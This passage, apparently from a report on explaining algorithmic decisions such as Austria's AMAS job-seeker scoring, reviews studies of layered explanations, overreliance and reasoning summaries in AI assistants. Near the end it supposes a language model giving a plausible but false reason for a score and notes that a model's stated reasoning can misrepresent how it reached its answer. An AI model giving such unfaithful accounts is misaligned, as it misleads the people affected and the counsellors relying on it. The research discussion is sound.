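Some of the contradictions disappear when we compare the same outcome. Cheng's participants predicted the algorithm better when they saw its workings, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh's did so when they had the two-feature model. The harm appeared only when people had to notice that the model was wrong. Neither Cheng nor Kizilcec found that the amount of explanation changed trust overall. Kizilcec found his effect by separating disappointed people from the rest. Cheng could not have done this because nobody in the admissions experiment received a decision.

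The two experiments that showed people the model's workings had different results for larger models. Cheng's interface showed 15 attributes and still helped, whereas people who saw eight coefficients in the property experiment were the worst at predicting the model's output. This may be because Cheng's bar chart did the addition for people and marked the borders between groups, while people using the property model had to multiply and add eight figures in their heads. Cheng also paid a bonus for correct answers. Harald's equation is more like the property model because it is printed as a list of coefficients.

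A single change can also alter several kinds of detail at once. Giving a Vienna reader the exact weights instead of the rough ones makes the explanation sounder, adds figures and introduces the idea of a coefficient. The experiments suggest that these changes have different effects. If readers did worse with the exact weights, the researchers could not tell whether the figures or the new idea was the cause. Kulesza's music experiment varied soundness and completeness separately, but it had only four or five people in each group.

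The stakes and instructions also differed. Unlike learners on the online course, people who judged recommendations for aliens had no reason to care about the answer. The instructions in the alien experiments put accuracy first, so people took longer when explanations were more complex. Under a fixed time limit like the one in Vienna, the same difficulty might have led to wrong answers.

Finally, ratings and test results often differ, and not always in the same direction. Relying on questionnaires alone would have led a researcher to the wrong conclusion in three experiments. In Cheng's, seeing the workings raised scores but did not raise self-reported understanding by much. In Bove's, satisfaction rose more clearly than scores. In the first property experiment, participants said they were more confident in the predictions of the visible two-feature model than in those of the hidden eight-feature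 one, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second property experiment.

| Study | Kind of detail varied | Outcome | Direction with more detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Visible workings | Tested understanding | Better, by less than one question in 12 |
| | | Self-reported understanding, trust | No clear change |
| | Adjustable inputs | Tested understanding | Better, but slower |
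| Bove and colleagues | More subjects (context) | Tested understanding | Not significantly better |
| | | Satisfaction | Higher |
| Narayanan and colleagues | More lines and new concepts | Speed | Slower |
| | | Accuracy | Small, mixed changes |
| Lage and colleagues | More lines and new concepts | Speed | Slower, especially with new concepts |
| | | Accuracy | No clear change |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Visible workings, two features | Predicting the model | Better |
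| | Visible workings | Correcting the model's errors | Worse, unless people estimated first or saw a warning |
| | Visible workings, eight features | Predicting the model, own estimates | Worst of all versions |
| Kizilcec | Reasons for the procedure, then individual figures | Trust after a disappointing grade | Higher with the reasons, lower again with the figures |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Truthful highlights compared with none | Reported trust | No gain |
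| | | Following wrong advice from an accurate program | More often |
| *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* | More interaction | Trust, perceived quality | Higher |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Longer text from a language model | Confidence in the answer | Higher, even without better answers |
| Chatti and colleagues | Three levels in a recommender | Perception of the system | Studied in relation to personal characteristics |

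## Whether people ask for more detail, and ways to guide them to it

An on-request explanation doesn't help people who never open it. The Vienna participants had an overview of 36 questions, a researcher to hand them the sheets and a fixed period for reading. A job-seeker at home with a letter from AMS has none of these. Their situation is closer to that of someone shown a privacy notice, which most people see alone and in a hurry.

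### How often people open the next layer

Almost nobody opens the privacy notice on ordinary websites. In figures the law firm Linklaters published for British organisations, about one in 2,500 of the 74 million people who visited Channel 4's website in one year looked at its privacy notice.

Many people skip the detail even when reading it could earn them money. In the trials reported in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), participants knew that they would answer questions about a company's material and earn a small sum for each correct answer. Only about one in six opened a mock shop's privacy policy when it was behind an ordinary link.

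In experiments, some AI systems have let people choose whether to see an explanation or more detail. The hotel recommender in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* let people click from a short reason to customers' opinions and then to single comments. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes a system with buttons for the evidence for and against a decision. The tutoring program in *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) gave hints and explained them on request. In the game described in *Can You Explain That?* (2019), people worked with an AI system to find a secret image, and they lost time and two points each time they used an explanation.

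| Source | What people could open | How many did |
|---|---|---|
| Linklaters | British Library's privacy notice | 1 in 14,000 visitors |
| Linklaters | Information Commissioner's privacy notice | 1 in 200 visitors |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Mock shop's privacy policy | 16% |
| *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* | Any of the deeper levels | 48% |
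| *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* | Evidence for and against | 63% in every round |
| *Toward Personalized XAI* | Reasons for a hint | 75% of hints, on average |
| *Can You Explain That?* | Explanation at a cost | 61% of games in the first half, 91% in the second |

The higher figures come from people who had agreed to take part in a study and could open the explanation from their task with one click. The hotel researchers also excluded anyone who had not really used the system, which probably raised their figure. An employment office should expect a figure between those for the shop and the hotel recommender.

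Players of the image game seem to have learned that explanations were worth the penalty. They won 47% of the games in which they used one and 28% of the others. But players chose when to use explanations, so better players may have used them more often.

Fewer people also open the deeper levels. When the hotel explanations were shown as a table, 56% of people opened the customers' opinions but only 22% went on to comments on a specific feature. With bar charts, the figures were 50% and 19%. These drops are slightly steeper than Nielsen's estimate that each further level halves the chance of people finding something. With plain text, fewer than 4% opened either level, so the design of the first layer can matter more than the content of the second.

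### Who asks, and when

The people who need more detail are not always the ones who ask for it. In the hotel experiment, people who were less familiar with charts and tables used the deeper options more, which is encouraging because they presumably had more to clear up. But in a later study of a tutoring program, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), nine people never opened an explanation. A bigger button would have helped only the three who had not noticed it. Of the others, four saw no need for an explanation and two wanted to concentrate on the problem.

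People also look less closely when a system confirms what they already think. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants spent little more than half as long on an explanation when the AI agreed with their first choice. This saves time when both are right. But a counsellor who already thinks Harald has poor chances would have little reason to check why AMAS predicts the same, and nobody would notice that the record omits his care for his mother.

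### Layered notices put to the test

Click rates do not measure what people miss. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, gave 749 internet users one privacy policy each and asked them four questions about it. Each person got a company's ordinary policy, a layered notice that began with a one-screen summary, or a standardised report called Privacy Finder. The researchers put the Privacy Finder report on a single page because people in earlier tests had rarely expanded it.

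The hardest question was whether the company could use a customer's phone number for telemarketing. Privacy Finder readers were right 61% of the time, readers of ordinary policies 39% and readers of layered notices 28%. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have been right 33% of the time. The short layers did not answer the question clearly, and McDonald and colleagues infer from the wrong answers that few people went on to the full policy.

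The comparison is a little unfair to layered notices, because the researchers tested them for only three of the six companies. Readers of those three companies' ordinary policies were right about 35% of the time, so the gap among the same companies is nearer seven points than eleven. Two of the three had published a layered notice. The researchers wrote the third, and it did better than that company's ordinary policy.

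People rated the layered notices as the easiest to understand and answered the telemarketing question faster with them, in 5.7 minutes instead of 8.2. This is worrying because a reader who quickly gets a clear but wrong impression has no reason to open the next layer.

The contents of the first layer made a large difference. The researchers' summary included instructions for leaving the company's email marketing list, and 92% of readers correctly said that there was a link for this. Another company's published summary had the link but labelled it only "Web form", and 18% of readers answered correctly.

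A decade later, the Behavioural Insights Team tried a different kind of layering on a mock price comparison site. It put seven key points about privacy under headings that people had to click, while a control group saw the same points in a paragraph. People with the headings answered slightly fewer questions correctly, though the difference was not statistically significant. The team suspects the headings showed no benefit because seven clicks were too much work.

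### Two ways an on-request layer fails

The first is an unopened layer containing a fact that would change what the person does. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested an extreme case with a fictitious social network called NameDrop. According to IBTimes UK, 74% of users joined without reading the privacy policy, and 98% missed a planted clause requiring them to give up their first-born child. A more realistic example is the third-level Vienna sheet stating that job-seekers could not contest the system's decision.

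A reader can also have the opposite problem, asking for everything and then being overwhelmed. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) describes people who tried an interactive display of an AI system's reasoning and either ignored it or played with it so much that the session ran long. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The same could happen to Harald if he read all nine sheets on system details and had no energy left for the one on correcting his data.

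There is much less evidence for the second failure. People who open everything differ from people who open little, so a poor result among them would not prove that the extra reading caused it. An office with limited time should worry about unopened layers first.

### Keeping decisive facts in the base layer

The most direct remedy is to require that every decisive fact appear at the base level. Somebody goes through all the explanations and moves a fact up if learning it would change how a person who had read only the base level would act. For AMAS, that would include the fact that no appeal is possible.

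The rule protects people who never click, and the result for the marketing list suggests that it works. It also removes the temptation for an office that wants fewer objections to keep the objection form available but place it two levels down. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the cookie banners that people saw and found that putting options behind extra clicks strongly shifted their choices towards whatever was easier to reach.

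The rule fails when too many facts qualify. The decisive facts for Harald differ from those for a woman with children or a citizen with a vote, and a base layer that served all of them could grow into the long document it was supposed to replace. The office could keep it short by writing separate base layers for separate decisions, such as whether to object to a score and whether to vote for the system, but someone would still have to decide which losses count.

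### Summaries, labels and cross-references

A summary presents selected key points from a long text where people will see them anyway. In the Behavioural Insights Team's first trial, people who bought a T-shirt from a mock shop could click through to the terms and conditions. On average, they answered 3.4 of eight questions correctly. When four key terms also appeared on the page as short questions and answers, the average rose to 4.6.

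Adding a summary did not lead people to skip the details here. About as many people opened the full terms as before, and they knew no less about the terms that the summary omitted. A third group, which had the full text in a scrollable box on the page, knew the most about those omitted terms. If an explanation is short enough, it may be better to print the summary and the details on the same page than to put the details behind a click.

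A good label can also lead people to the next layer. The team doubled the share of people who opened a privacy policy, from about 16% to 33%, by saying that it took less than five minutes to read. Nobody knows whether this would work for a text that takes an hour. Another version, which addressed people by name and told them they were in control of their data, led fewer people to open the policy but was followed by the best scores on a test of what people had learned.

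Cross-references help readers who have only half of an answer. The writer lists which explanations people need together and adds a line to each, pointing to the others. The group of Vienna managers who could not calculate Harald's score might have managed it if the sheet on the formula had included a line about requesting the exact weights. Cross-references must be rare, because McDonald and colleagues treat frequent references to other parts of a policy as a sign of difficulty. The hardest policy in their study had 27.

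### Recommending the next explanation

A system could ask people what matters to them and suggest what to look at next, instead of leaving them with a list of 36 questions. The hotel recommender did something like this. Participants ranked the five hotel features they cared about most. The system then looked for an earlier customer with similar priorities and used that customer's profile to sort the hotels and the features in the explanations, so that participants would see the features most relevant to them first.

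AMS could do this without any earlier customers. A counsellor might ask Harald whether he wants to retrain, check his record or understand the score, and each answer would lead to two or three sheets from different categories. If he chose retraining, the sheets would cover what group C means for courses, who decides on exceptions and how to have a disagreement noted.

We don't know whether such sorting helps, because everyone in the hotel experiment had it. It also relies on people knowing their own interests. Harald would not say he was interested in how AMAS records care duties, because he doesn't know it ignores his. Recommendations therefore need to include at least one item the person did not ask for.

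A stronger form of guidance is to open the explanation automatically. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, one group saw the first page of the explanation together with the hint and used the explanations more. The program also asked people to confirm if they tried to close the explanation early. Seven of the ten people who saw this message dismissed it, so the increase came mainly from showing the page without requiring a click.

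Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, also suggest looking for the right moment to explain. They cite research on a simulated diagnosis system in which explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. An office could offer an explanation whenever a job-seeker's group changed, which is easier to detect than surprise.

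### Making people think first

Some researchers worry less about unopened explanations than about people who see an AI system's answer and stop thinking. Cognitive forcing means designing the interface so that people have to think for themselves before they rely on the system. In the best-known test, published in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made people decide before seeing the system's suggestion, wait for it, or click to see it. The click version is also an on-request layer, but it holds back the answer instead of the explanation.

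These designs reduced overreliance, meaning that people followed fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and its explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an office that chose its interface by a satisfaction survey would probably reject the most effective one. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than those who don't. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes the trade-off as less overreliance in exchange for more effort.

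The prompt could be a box where a counsellor enters his own estimate, or a question to Harald about which facts of his working life the office should know. Harald might then mention caring for his mother before anyone had seen a number. But having to write in a box would be another obstacle for someone who struggles to write German.

Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation doesn't guarantee that people will use their own knowledge. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which people knew they had information that the AI lacked, and had to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning still made less use of what only they knew. In the property experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, by contrast, seeing the model's coefficients did no harm once people had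 made their own estimates. This may be because written reasoning contains arguments for the recommendation, while a list of coefficients doesn't. Neglecting what only they know is a serious problem for a counsellor, whose value to Harald is largely in knowing things that are not in the record.

### Explanations in conversation

A language model could choose how much detail to give. For example, a job-seeker could type "Why can't I get the course?", read a two-sentence answer and ask again if she wants more. She can use her own words, and nobody has to set the levels of detail in advance.

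*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* develops this idea from interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The nurses differed in qualifications and in their command of German, so a single text was unlikely to suit them all. Interviewees complained of overload and asked for information in stages, and the researchers made managing the flow of information one of their five design dimensions. They illustrate their principles with mock-up screens, so the interviews are evidence of a demand for such explanations, but whether they work still needs testing.

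Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, did test a chatbot, though with production data instead of explanations. They gave 134 industrial decision-makers three tasks of increasing complexity and either a language-model chatbot or a dashboard with charts. People with the chatbot reported less mental effort overall and finished the easier tasks faster. Both advantages shrank as the tasks required combining more information. Neither tool was consistently better for accuracy, and participants did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for later decisions.

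This probably carries over to explanations. A chatbot would find a single fact, such as whether Harald can have an entry corrected, faster than he could. To judge whether his score is fair, he has to compare the weights, the missing inputs and the consequences of group C, and he would do that better with the sheets spread out on a table. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining a chatbot with a visual overview and evidence that people can check.

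The greater risk is that the answer sounds plausible but is wrong. A language model asked why Harald is in group C might reply that AMAS rated his motivation to work as low. That sounds sensible, but AMAS has no input for motivation, so Harald would then try to prove his enthusiasm without any effect on the result. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* increases this risk by putting plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive technical detail where appropriate, although it also raises the question of how such explanations can stay faithful to the system. *Watching AI Think* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations in dialogue improved people's understanding and trust compared with conventional ones, but also made them rely too much on the AI.

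An office could limit the damage by letting the model answer only from explanations that people have checked, and by having an ordinary program do the arithmetic. The model would choose and rephrase these explanations, and the screen would show the original next to the answer. People would still need to look at the original to notice a mistake. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a test of a research assistant that linked each claim to its evidence. Participants trusted the language model less but relied on it about as much as before. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* mentions research finding that citations can raise trust even when the cited source barely supports the claim. Source links are still worth having, mainly because they let a counsellor or an advice centre check an answer later.

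### Reasoning summaries in chat assistants

Many people already use chat assistants that offer more detail on request. Current models often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and ChatGPT, for instance, typically puts a summary of it in a drop-down. The answer is the base level, the summary is the second, and the full reasoning, where a company shows it, is the third.

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting an AI system's reasoning, which appeared immediately, after a short delay, or with a button to show and hide it. The 68 participants checked factual claims, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Trust and how often people accepted the answer did not differ significantly between the versions, but with only 22 or 23 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Adding one sentence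 to the end of the reasoning had a larger effect. People accepted 96% of answers when that sentence expressed confidence and 84% when it expressed doubt.

Participants also accepted 86% of answers with flawed reasoning, compared with 94% of those with correct reasoning. Accepting an answer with flawed reasoning was not always a mistake, because the answer could still be right. In the Miami example, the flawed reasoning put the city in California but still correctly concluded that it is not on the West Coast. Several people wanted a summary first and the full version on request.

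*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a summary in a larger experiment. In it, 559 people worked on ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from a language model that got five of the ten right by itself.

| What people saw | Problems solved | Own estimate | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
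| Summary of the reasoning with the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full reasoning, then the answer at the press of a button | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The summary raised people's trust but did not help them solve more problems. The full reasoning seems to have done harm, but Fernandes and colleagues had to use a different model for it because the one used for the other two versions does not reveal its full reasoning. Both models were equally accurate on these problems, but one may have written more confusing text. The button was also a forcing design, meant to make people think before they saw the answer, but it did not prevent the apparent harm.

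Long reasoning is hard to use even for people who want to check it. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that it was repetitive and had no summary, and one wanted a tool to flag possible errors. After using an editable display in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), seven users felt more cautious about the final answer and seven felt less cautious. One of them said that reading so much would not be practical every time. Shortening the text does not prevent misplaced trust, since *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* found much the same harm with brief reasoning as with extensive.

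Neither Sun's team nor Fernandes's team reports how often people open such a drop-down without being asked. Fernandes's team left the drop-down out of their experiment to keep the design simple, so they tested summaries that everyone saw.

The added detail may also be inaccurate, because the text that a model writes as its reasoning can differ from the computation that produced the answer. Fernandes and colleagues advise treating this text as part of the interface rather than as a way to see how the model works. A counsellor who expands the summary under a chatbot's forecast for Harald may get a persuasive but partly untrue account of system details. He will not learn whether AMS allows him to use the forecast, however far he expands the summary.
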